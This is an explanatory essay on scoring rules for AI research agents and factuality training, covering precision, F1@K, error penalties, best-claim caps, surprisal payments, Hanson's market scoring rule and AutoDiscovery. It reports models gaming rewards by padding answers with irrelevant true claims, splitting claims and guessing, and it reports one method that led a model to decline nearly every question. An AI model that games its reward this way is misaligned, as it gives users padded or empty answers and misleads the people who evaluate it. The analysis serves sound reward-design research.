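Rating the value of every claim takes a judge who knows the subject, or a model that can stand in for one. It takes less work to keep the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts and change only how the score combines them. Most rules of this kind need only the number of supported claims in a report, S, and the total number of claims, T. Developers designed many of these rules to make chatbots more accurate, so the rules handle false claims better than trivial ones.

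### One report under six rules

Precision is S/T, the share of claims that the verifier supports. It doesn't reflect how much a report says, so developers often combine it with a measure of quantity. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall here is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall (*FactReasoner*, 2025).

The table applies six rules to a report with ten claims, six of them supported, and to three altered versions of that report. In the padded version, the agent adds ten trivial but true claims. In the split version, it divides every claim into two that pass or fail together. In the last version, it keeps only the claim it is most sure of, which passes.

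| Rule | Formula | Original (S = 6, T = 10) | Padded (16, 20) | Split (12, 20) | Surest claim only (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | S | 6 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Precision | S/T | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1@K, with K = 20 | 2PR/(P + R) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed precision | S/(1 + T) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic count | log(1 + S) | 1.95 | 2.83 | 2.56 | 0.69 |
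| Penalty of 4 per failed claim | S − 4(T − S) | −10 | 0 | −20 | 1 |

Padding raises the score under every rule because each formula counts a trivial truth the same as any other supported claim. A filter such as *Core* could remove trivial claims before S and T are calculated.

The rules differ more on splitting, which doubles the plain count but raises F1@K by 50%, the logarithmic count by 32% and smoothed precision by 5%. Precision stays the same only because the agent split supported and unsupported claims alike. Splitting only the supported claims would raise precision, as in the FIRE-Bench example.

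F1@K also rewards guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of passing is above S/(T + K). For the original report this threshold is 20%, so the agent can gain by adding a claim that will probably fail. Under precision alone, the threshold would be 60%. Once S reaches K, recall can't increase, so another claim helps only if it raises precision.

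The choice of K also affects the score. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces, so adding a model to the group can change every model's score. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored one set of biographies with values of K from 5 to 29, the untrained model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.33 even though its answers were the same. If the designer has fixed the units in advance, the number of planned units is a less arbitrary choice for K.

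With a logarithmic score, each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. The seventh adds 0.13 and the hundred-and-first adds 0.01. The gain never reaches zero, so splitting a claim still raises the score. The training formula described earlier can also cancel this reduction, because it divides by the spread of scores in a group.

### What models learned from these rewards

Several teams have trained language models using such rules, and the results show how the models respond to them. The results don't show how a research agent would divide its budget, because the models only answered questions and did not run experiments or choose what to study.

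Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the reward

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw.

A program extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. The term w is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ sets the weight given to relevance. The team trained models with these terms switched on or off and tested them on six sets of questions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

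| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
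| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

By S and T alone, the third row has the best combination of accuracy and detail, but its answers were the least preferred because the model had filled them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was, and it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

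At λ = 0.01, the detail bonus for going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. Safe general statements increase both the bonus and precision, so the model may have added them mainly because they raise precision. Some of the difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Rewarding relevance brought the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers back above 50%. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold pushed the rate below 50% again, although the trained model then wrote 88% more supported claims than the untrained one. No people checked GPT-4o's judgements.

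*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce this method and four others. None clearly improved on the untrained model across a common set of tests. In the rerun of the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original study, and the number of supported claims fell. This is weak evidence that the method fails, because the rerun used about a tenth of the original training.

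In the reproduction, 36% of the biographies that the retrained model wrote contained true but irrelevant claims. This doesn't show that the reward caused the padding, since the share was as high as 46% for the other methods that gave long answers. But the reward would still favour padding, because it rises with the number of such claims.

When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one version of the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. A relevant biography at the model's average precision of 34% would score about 0.34, plus at most 0.1 for relevance. That bonus is too small to make up the difference, so relevance works better as a condition that a claim must meet before it counts.

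Discarding every claim that an automatic filter marks as irrelevant will lose many relevant ones, because models often misjudge relevance. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

Claim extraction adds noise to every formula. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims. In a group of otherwise equal reports, one extra claim from the extraction program could decide which report training favours.

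One of the five methods, FactAlign, trained on F1@100. It labelled answers as good if they scored above a threshold based on the model's own average. The published model made about 6% more supported claims than its starting point and 19% fewer unsupported ones, with almost no change in the total number of claims. But when the researchers retrained a smaller model without part of the original data, its claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0 and its F1@100 fell. Training on F1@100 therefore doesn't always lead to more claims, and the other training data seem to matter as much as the formula.

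A reward based mainly on accuracy can lead a model to make fewer claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the main reward for a long answer only if every claim in it was supported. In one version, the share of correct claims on a set of general-knowledge questions rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, but the average answer shrank from 22.6 claims to 11.2, so the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11. The model had learned to avoid errors largely by saying less, even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers.

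To get the detail back, Wang, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the number of claims, measured against the untrained model's answer and capped at that level. Answers grew longer, but they were the least accurate of the versions compared on all three tests. This reward counted false claims as well as true ones, so a count of verified claims might have hurt accuracy less. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's. That failed to increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones with errors.

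### Penalties for failed claims

Suppose that a confirmed claim earns 1 point, a refuted claim loses λ points and an unsubmitted claim earns nothing. (This λ is a penalty, unrelated to the weight on detail above.) If the agent thinks a claim will pass with probability p, submitting it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4, the agent should submit only claims it is more than 80% sure of. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

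*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for AI tests. It notes that several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Without a penalty, a student or model that doesn't know the answer scores best by guessing.

The penalty discourages a research agent from submitting uncertain claims as well as wrong ones. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that sleep apnoea explains the link between naps and blood pressure. With a penalty of 4, submitting that claim would lose 0.5 points on average. Submitting "Blood pressure rises with age", at 95% confidence, would earn 0.75 on average, and restating it ten times would earn 7.5. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to split doubtful claims, but the agent can still gain points by splitting safe ones.

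The accuracy figures for Kosmos show which claims would disappear. The table counts every statement that the experts did not confirm as refuted.

| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Refuted | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 8 | 39 | 15 |
| Literature | 23 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| Synthesis (interpretation) | 11 | 8 | 3 | −21 |
| All | 81 | 21 | 60 | −3 |

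With a penalty of 4, the three reports together would score −3, and deleting every interpretation would raise that to 18. A penalty of 1 would leave the interpretations with a small positive score. A designer who wants interpretation and a strict standard for numbers could penalize interpretations and numbers differently, although the agent might then present a doubtful number as an interpretation.

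An agent can still test a bold hypothesis privately and stay silent if it fails, losing only the effort it spent. The penalty does harm when the test gives promising but not conclusive evidence, because it discourages the agent from reporting the claim. Such claims are often the ones that another scientist would most like to hear about and follow up.

Models can learn to follow a threshold, though not perfectly. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to read a target accuracy in its instructions and decide whether to answer. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target. Multiplying these averages suggests that, out of 100 questions, the model gave roughly 16 fewer wrong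 answers and about 14 fewer right ones at the 90% target than at the 10% target.

An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, with their model behaving the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced this to the same division by the spread of scores that can cancel a logarithmic discount. Most groups of answers contained only one or two different scores, and when there are two, the division gives the same advantages whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. They removed the division, then scaled down the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. The problem should be less severe for research agents, because a report with many claims can take many different scores. A designer should still check that the size of the penalty affects what the agent learns.

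Models can also learn to decline almost every question. Another method in the reproduction study, KnowRL, gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining scored better on average whenever the chance of a correct answer was below two thirds. In four of the five training runs, the model ended up declining at least 96% of questions. In the fifth, which combined a preparatory training stage with a lower learning rate, it declined almost none, so the reward alone did not determine the outcome.

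The model released by KnowRL's developers declined to answer 93% of 500 test questions, up from 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure counted only the questions it answered. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* therefore recommends reporting claim counts and refusal rates alongside accuracy.

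Rewarding facts and penalising errors also seem to have opposite effects on the number of incorrect claims. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers to 200 health prompts at 11 points in training. Answers that scored better on items asking for particular facts tended to contain more claims and slightly more incorrect ones, while those that scored better on items asking for the absence of errors tended to contain slightly fewer incorrect claims. These correlations were all below 0.2, so they are only weak evidence of what either kind of item does.

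A heavy penalty also requires a verifier that rarely rejects true claims. Among the hand-labelled claims on which both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the automatic verifier's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of those rejected claims did have support. The verifier gave the same verdict to claims that the evidence contradicted and claims for which it found no evidence. New research findings are especially likely to fall into the second group.

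The designer can separate refuted claims from unresolved ones and penalise only the refuted ones. If a claim has probability p of being confirmed and q of being refuted, and otherwise remains unresolved, the agent gains on average by submitting it when p is greater than 4q. A claim with a 40% chance of confirmation and a 5% chance of refutation would earn 0.2 points on average. If unresolved claims counted as refuted, the same claim would lose 2 points on average. However, penalising only refuted claims gives the agent a reason to write vague ones, because they are hard to refute.

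### Scoring only the best few claims

A cap can also limit how many claims count toward the score. The designer rates each supported claim for value and adds up the m highest ratings. TruthInsightBench comes close to this by basing most of its score on an agent's two best claims.

The cap changes how the agent should use its budget. In the earlier example with a budget of 100 units, a bold hypothesis was worth attempting under a plain count only if a success counted as much as 237.5 descriptive claims.

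If only the best two claims count, the agent can spend 50 units on descriptive claims and almost certainly fill both places, for 2 points. Another 50 descriptive claims would add nothing. If it instead spends the remaining 50 units on one attempt at the bold hypothesis, which has a 20% chance of passing and is worth V points, it gains 0.2 × (V − 1) on average. The attempt is therefore worthwhile whenever V is greater than 1.

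This works only if the value ratings separate the two kinds of claim. F1@K also caps the number of claims but gives each the same value, so an agent can fill the quota of 20 with easy ones and has no reason to replace them. The budget also has to be fixed. If the operator divides the score by the amount spent, the agent will score best by stopping after two cheap claims.

If only an agent's best three claims count, splitting can still raise its score until split claims fill all three places. An agent whose best three claims have values of 5, 2 and 2 scores 9, but it could score 15 by stating the best one in three ways. The designer therefore needs to merge overlapping claims before choosing the best ones.

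A score based only on an agent's best claims also depends on who picks them. If the judge rates every claim and keeps the highest ratings, each extra claim gives the agent another chance of being rated too high by mistake. Suppose every claim deserves a 3 and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average size of 0.6 points, about what the StatefulDiscovery study measured. The highest rating would then average about 4.2 among ten claims and about 4.9 among 100. To remove this advantage, the designer can make the agent name its best claims before the judge sees any of them. The verifier then has fewer claims to check, although it should still check a random sample of the others if people will rely on the full report.

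British universities already choose their best work in this way. Expert panels read a limited selection of each university's work in periodic government assessments that help decide its funding. *Evolving Document Patterns in UK Research Assessment Cycles* (Adams, Gurney and colleagues, 2020) lists a limit of four outputs per researcher in each assessment from 1996 to 2014. In 2021, according to EdCentral, universities had to submit between one and five per person, with an average of 2.5.

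REF 2029 (2025), which sets out the current rules, keeps the average at 2.5 outputs per full-time post and expects no more than five from any one person in a subject. It also addresses splitting. If two outputs share substantial material, the panel assesses that material only once. If they are too similar to count separately, the university gets the lowest grade for the "missing" output. An unusually large piece of work can count as two, which reduces the incentive to split it. A designer could apply the rules on overlap and large outputs to an agent's claims.

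In 2020, China limited how many works reviewers consider in research evaluations. Zhang and Sivertsen's *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation* describes a change from counting publications to expert review of a limited set of "representative work". HKUST Library's *China Sets Off for New Evaluation Systems Outside of SCI* gives the limit as five works for a basic research project or a natural science award, and 20 or 40 for research institutions.

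When British research assessments counted only a few pieces of work, people increasingly chose to submit journal articles. Between 1996 and 2014, articles rose from 57% to 91% of the work submitted in engineering and from 49% to 82% in the social sciences, though no panel had asked for them. Engineers had previously submitted many conference papers, and social scientists many books. Researchers had plenty to choose from, since Adams and colleagues estimate that they produced well over three times as much work as the 2008 assessment needed.

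Universities also favoured famous journals. In the 2008 assessment, they submitted 740 different papers from *Nature*. More than 100 of these had received less than a quarter of the average citations for *Nature* papers from the same year, and some of their authors had more widely cited papers elsewhere they could have submitted. Citations are a rough guide to quality, so a few of these choices may have been right. But people seem to have chosen what they expected the panel to respect, and an agent that names its own best claims may likewise learn to pick the ones its judge favours.

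A cap doesn't stop people from rushing, either. *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined 3.6 million publications by British researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in lower-impact journals than those published just after. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018) reported that an earlier version of the study found 35% more publications before the deadline and 12% fewer citations.

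These findings concern deadlines, and none of the studies compares researchers under a cap with similar researchers who had no limit, so the effect of the cap itself is unknown. In Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research new study shows*, Groen-Xu argues that researchers with too little time may stick to "low-hanging fruit", while those with too much may be slow to abandon failing projects. The same applies to a research agent's budget. A cap makes a bold hypothesis worth trying only if the agent has enough budget left to test it after filling its places with safe claims. In the example above, an agent with 40 units could not attempt the bold hypothesis.

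## Paying for information gained

Counting only an agent's best claims works if someone can rate their value well. A designer can instead pay for each verified claim according to how unlikely it seemed beforehand. This requires a reference probability, q, which is the probability that a chosen person or model gives the claim before seeing the agent's evidence. When the verifier confirms the claim, the agent earns its surprisal,

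−log₂ q,

measured in bits. A claim that was as likely to be true as false earns one bit, and the payment rises by another bit each time q halves. The table uses invented probabilities for three claims from the nap study.

| Claim | Reference probability | Payment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure rises with age | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| People who take long naps have higher blood pressure in the evening | 0.5 | 1 |
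| Sleep apnoea explains the link between long naps and blood pressure | 0.05 | 4.32 |

An agent would need about 300 claims as obvious as the first to earn as much as it would for the third.

### Why splitting earns nothing extra

The third claim implies the second, because apnoea can't explain a link that doesn't exist. Suppose the link has a reference probability of 0.5, and the explanation has a reference probability of 0.1 once the verifier has confirmed the link. The explanation's initial probability is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

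An agent that reports only the explanation earns 4.32 bits. If it reports the link first, it earns 1 bit for that and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits for the explanation, which again makes 4.32. The same holds for any number of parts, because

q(c₁ and … and cₖ) = q(c₁) × q(c₂ given c₁) × … × q(cₖ given all the earlier claims),

and logarithms turn this product into a sum. The payments for the parts therefore add up to the payment for the whole, however the agent divides it and whatever order it chooses. If it reports the explanation first, the link earns nothing afterwards, because it is already certain. A reworded claim earns nothing for the same reason.

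The proof fails if the designer scores each claim separately. The link would then earn 1 bit and the explanation 4.32, totaling 5.32, even though the explanation already contains the link. Ten rewordings of the explanation would earn 43.2 bits.

An agent still benefits from splitting a finding honestly. If the link is real but apnoea doesn't explain it, an agent that reported both claims earns 1 bit, while one that reported only the explanation earns nothing.

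### Making wrong guesses cost something

Surprisal payment has a serious flaw because it doesn't penalize failed claims. An agent could submit 100 unrelated guesses, each with a 0.05 probability of being true. About five would pass, earning a total of 21.6 bits, and the verifier would have done all the research.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a rule that removes this incentive. It builds on proper scoring rules, which *Tell Me Why* (2025) defines as rules under which people can't raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. In Hanson's version, each claim has a public probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. With logarithmic scores, an agent that moves the probability from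 q to r earns

log₂(r/q) if the claim is true, and log₂((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it is false.

Suppose the agent raises the probability of the apnoea explanation from 0.05 to 0.9. It gains 4.17 bits if the explanation is true and loses 3.25 bits if it is false. The next table shows its average gain for different levels of the agent's actual confidence.

| Agent's real confidence | Average if it reports 0.9 | Average if it reports its real confidence |
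|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no new evidence) | −2.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.46 | +1.20 |
| 0.9 | +3.43 | +3.43 |

Guessing now loses points, and the agent does best by reporting what it believes. A refutation can earn points too. If doctors think a treatment has an 80% chance of working and the agent's analysis lowers this to 10%, the agent earns log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 bits if the treatment doesn't work and loses 3 bits if it does.

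An agent gains nothing by releasing its evidence in instalments. Moving the probability from 0.05 to 0.3 and then to 0.9 earns 2.58 + 1.58 bits for a true claim, the same 4.17 as a single move, apart from rounding. A second agent that repeats the finding earns nothing, because the probability is already 0.9. Hanson shows that the total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities. A funder who starts from their own honest estimates can therefore expect to pay at most the entropy of those estimates, a measure of their initial uncertainty. For 20 unrelated questions with even odds, that limit is 20 bits however many reports the agents submit, whereas paying by a plain count of findings has no limit.

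The logarithmic rule also lets an agent bet on one claim given another. For example, an agent may have evidence about whether apnoea would explain the link, but none about whether the link exists. It can then change the first probability without changing the second. Hanson proves that no other market scoring rule allows this when there are three or more possible outcomes. But the calculations can become very slow, because 20 yes-or-no claims have over a million possible combinations.

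One practical difficulty is that an agent must know how confident to be. *MarketBench* (2026) found that current agents can't reliably predict which tasks they will solve or how likely they are to succeed. Giving a model a short summary of its past behaviour improved its estimates, but they remained far from ideal. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. An agent that moves a probability from 0.05 to 0.999 loses 9.9 bits if the verifier rejects the claim, even if the rejection is a mistake. A designer can limit such losses by not accepting reported probabilities above, say, 0.99.

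The other difficulty is judging whether each claim is true, since many research questions have no date on which the answer becomes public. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling such questions with evidence that participants submit. In their example, the question is which of several language models is best at a task. Participants submit test questions with answers, and their beliefs about the winner. Once enough test questions have arrived, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more test questions correctly.

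Hossain and colleagues prove that participants can gain at most a small amount by hiding evidence or misreporting their beliefs. But they assume that participants already have their evidence, so the proof doesn't show that the market would pay enough to cover an expensive experiment. Agents could also gain by splitting if they can submit one piece of evidence as several. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the measure of evidence quality could exclude questions similar to earlier ones, which again requires merging duplicates.

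### What a decisive test is worth

The market rule pays for bold ideas less generously than the 4.32 bits might suggest. Suppose an experiment will settle a claim completely, moving its probability to 1 or 0. If the reference probability is accurate, the experiment earns on average

q × (−log₂ q) + (1 − q) × (−log₂(1 − q)).

| Reference probability | Bits if confirmed | Bits if refuted | Average bits |
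|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The large reward for confirming an unlikely claim comes too rarely to make up for the many refutations that earn almost nothing. An agent choosing between two experiments that take the same resources would pick one with even odds, because its expected reward is three and a half times that of one with a 5% chance of success. Testing a claim with a probability of 0.95 has the same expected reward as testing one with a probability of 0.05, 0.29 bits, and usually takes far fewer resources.

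If the reference probabilities match the pass rates of 95% and 20% and the claims are unrelated, testing the 100 descriptive claims in the earlier example is worth 28.6 bits, and testing the two bold hypotheses is worth 1.4. The hypotheses would have to count about 20 times as much to match the descriptive claims. That is a large improvement on the factor of 237.5 under a plain count, but the agent would still choose the descriptive claims.

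The rule favours bold work more when the agent has good reason to disagree with the reference. If the reference gives a hypothesis a 5% chance and the agent correctly believes it has a 50% chance, a decisive test scores 2.2 bits on average. An agent with better judgement than the reference can therefore score more by testing a hypothesis the reference considers unlikely than by testing one it gives a 50% chance.

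A designer can also change the payment per bit of information. Hanson's rule multiplies every payment by a constant, b, and the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect how important the question is. Setting b at 20 for the bold hypotheses and 1 for the descriptive claims would make the two kinds of work in the example about equally attractive. The designer must again judge value, but only once per question, before the agent starts.

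The designer should give related claims the same b, because the splitting proof depends on it. Suppose the apnoea explanation has a b of 20 and the link has a b of 1. The explanation earns 86.4 points if the agent reports it alone. If the agent reports the link first, it earns 1 point for the link and only 66.4 for the explanation. The agent would therefore score higher by withholding the link until it had tested the explanation.

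### How AutoDiscovery searches for surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a research agent that uses surprise to choose its own questions. It receives a dataset but no research goal, and works as follows:

1. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about its result.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are "true", it represents the model's belief as the distribution Beta(1 + k, 31 − k), which is centred near k/30 and is narrower when the answers agree.
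3. The model writes and runs code for the experiment, then reviews the result. It can fix failed code and revise an experiment once.
4. The system asks 30 more times, now showing the model the result, and adds these answers to the first 30 to form a new distribution.
5. It measures the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. A result counts as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5.
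6. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose what to test next. Each hypothesis is a point on a branching tree, and the model sees the earlier experiments on a branch when it proposes the next one. The search favours branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
7. After the last experiment, it groups hypotheses with similar wording and asks a model whether they describe the same relationship between the same variables in the same context. It merges them if more than 70% of the answers are yes.

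Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true" but only 3 of the next 30 are. The average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the finding counts as a surprise.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. The number of surprising hypotheses it found was 5–29% higher than with other search methods given the same budget and measure of surprise, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. These results used GPT-4o. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the tree search did no better than a simpler search that always followed the most promising branch.

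People also rated hypotheses from searches guided by four different rewards. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says the hypothesis is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
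| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised people, far more than with any other reward. Measuring the change in a model's beliefs evidently works better than asking the model whether it is surprised. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required only a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. The raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who said they knew the dataset and its field well gave an average of 0.62, so familiarity seems to have made little difference.

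Unlike a reward based on surprisal, AutoDiscovery's original reward counted each surprising finding as one. This matters for splitting because the reward was still a count, though of surprising findings instead of verified claims. In February 2026, the developers replaced the count with a reward that grows with the change in the model's average belief. They also had the model choose from five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because repeated yes-or-no answers exaggerated its leanings.

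The new reward is more informative, but it doesn't add up as logarithms do. Moving the apnoea explanation from 0.05 to 1 in one step is a change of 0.95. Moving the link from 0.5 to 1 and then the explanation from 0.1 to 1 is a total change of 1.4, so an agent would get a larger reward by splitting the finding.

### Surprises that earlier findings already imply

AutoDiscovery originally scored each claim separately. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that AutoDiscovery stores its results in the search tree without updating the model whose beliefs it measures. A finding can therefore count as surprising even if an earlier one implies it.

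Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. Before testing each new hypothesis, they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, then asked for its belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85 to 53. The share of original surprises that disappeared was higher, at 53.5%, because some other findings became surprising only after the model had seen the earlier results.

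Experts found the same problem, though less often. They judged that earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and eight of 32 in social science. These samples are small, but they suggest that scoring each finding separately gives too much credit to a quarter or more of such findings.

Showing the model 25 similar results removed slightly more surprises than showing it the entire history, and used about an eighth as much text in longer runs. A designer could use the same method to approximate a claim's probability given all earlier claims.

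Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. The search found more new surprises only after the team also made it skip near-duplicates, avoid hypotheses that earlier results made predictable, and prefer ones unlike those it had tested. Together, these changes raised the number of surprises that remained after accounting for earlier results by about 31%. The reward guided the search but did not train the model, so a corrected reward might have more effect in reinforcement learning.

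### Whose probability sets the price

Every reward in this section depends on the reference probability, and people with different knowledge will choose different probabilities. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.05 and a specialist gives it 0.9, the agent scores 4.32 bits using the model's estimate and 0.15 using the specialist's. If the model knows less than experts, the agent will be rewarded well for facts that experts already know. Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest giving the model information from the literature.

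A designer can also collect probabilities from several sources and use the highest one for each claim, which gives the lowest score. A fact then scores low if any source gave it a high probability. Splitting a finding still gains nothing, because the lowest scores for its parts can't add up to more than the lowest score for the whole.

The reference should come from a separate, unchanging model so that the model in training can't learn to score higher by expressing doubt before each test. AutoDiscovery uses the same model to propose hypotheses and to state its beliefs. This is reasonable for a search, but if a developer trained the model on this reward, the model could learn to do this.

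A reference model also has to distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this by showing models 96,000 sequences of published results on drugs, gene editing and human genetics and having them estimate the probability of a hypothesis. Even leading models scored about as well as a forecaster that always gives the overall share of true hypotheses as its estimate. If a reference model did the same, every verified claim would earn the same credit, and the score would again just count verified claims.

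Training on proper scoring rules improved the estimates considerably. In a task of choosing a series of experiments, the trained model was 2.5 times as efficient as the best of the leading models. The hypotheses came from three areas of biology with plenty of published data, so the training may help less where few answers are known.

For important questions, the designer can ask specialists instead. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the outcomes of experiments and rated how feasible each prediction was. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most feasible and 5% on those they considered infeasible. The models tested could not judge their own reliability in this way. When experts say they can't predict a result, the designer can set a less confident reference probability.

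### Surprising errors and unimportant facts

Unlikely claims are more often wrong, so giving them more credit also gives more credit to false claims that the verifier accepts by mistake. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the reference probabilities are accurate, over 99% of accepted claims with a probability of 0.9 will be true, but only half of those with a probability of 0.05 will be. Claims at 0.05, which score 4.32 bits, therefore need a stricter check than claims at 0.9, which score a fraction of a bit.

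Research on curiosity in AI has a related difficulty called the noisy TV problem. As Amayuelas and colleagues explain, an agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees may keep watching random noise, because it never learns to predict the noise. Researchers responded by rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead.

For a research agent, small subgroups are a likely source of noise, since extreme results are common in small samples. AutoDiscovery's instructions encourage the model to test hypotheses on subsets of the data. Re-running the code won't show which results are due to chance. A scorer can do the equivalent of rewarding better predictions by crediting a finding only if it also predicts data the agent has not seen.

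A fact can also be unexpected but unimportant. The exact average blood pressure of people who joined the nap study on a Tuesday might be any of 1,000 values, so stating it correctly would score about 10 bits, over twice as much as the apnoea explanation. Each further decimal place would add 3.32 bits. The designer can prevent this by giving credit only for the units fixed in advance, or by setting b close to zero for everything else.

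Human ratings of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses confirm that surprise and importance are different. People found the hypotheses from searching for changes in belief much more surprising than those from the other rewards, but no more interesting or useful. In the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, AutoDiscovery's claims also averaged only 2.59 out of 5 for value.

A surprising result can still be a good starting point for scientists. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported an example in its September newsletter. AutoDiscovery analysed a large public cancer dataset and found unexpected immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that doctors had thought provoked little immune response. Researchers found the same pattern in a second group of patients, then found immune cells around tumours in laboratory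 samples. These findings suggest that immunotherapy for the disease deserves more study.

It is hard to tell how typical this success is. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the system since its public launch in February. Ai2 doesn't say how many of these hypotheses scientists followed up on or how many held up in new data.

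## Making risky hypotheses worth testing

Fixed units, value ratings and credit for information remove most of the gain from splitting findings and stating trivial ones. They don't alone lead an agent to take risks, because a hypothesis that fails its test still earns little or no credit. Suppose two hypotheses about naps would be equally valuable if true and need the same computing to test, but one has a 95% chance of passing and the other 20%. Neither is trivial or can be split, yet the agent can expect almost five times as much credit from the first.

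In *Scientific Utopia*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe a study in which two of them tested 1,979 people and found that political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than extremists did. Before submitting the result, they repeated the study with 1,300 people and the effect vanished. The second study kept them from publishing a probable error, but it also left them without a paper that would have helped Motyl find a job. Nosek and colleagues doubt that special journals for negative results would solve this problem, because such journals confirm the low status of what they publish. Giving agents only a little credit for null results would have the same weakness.

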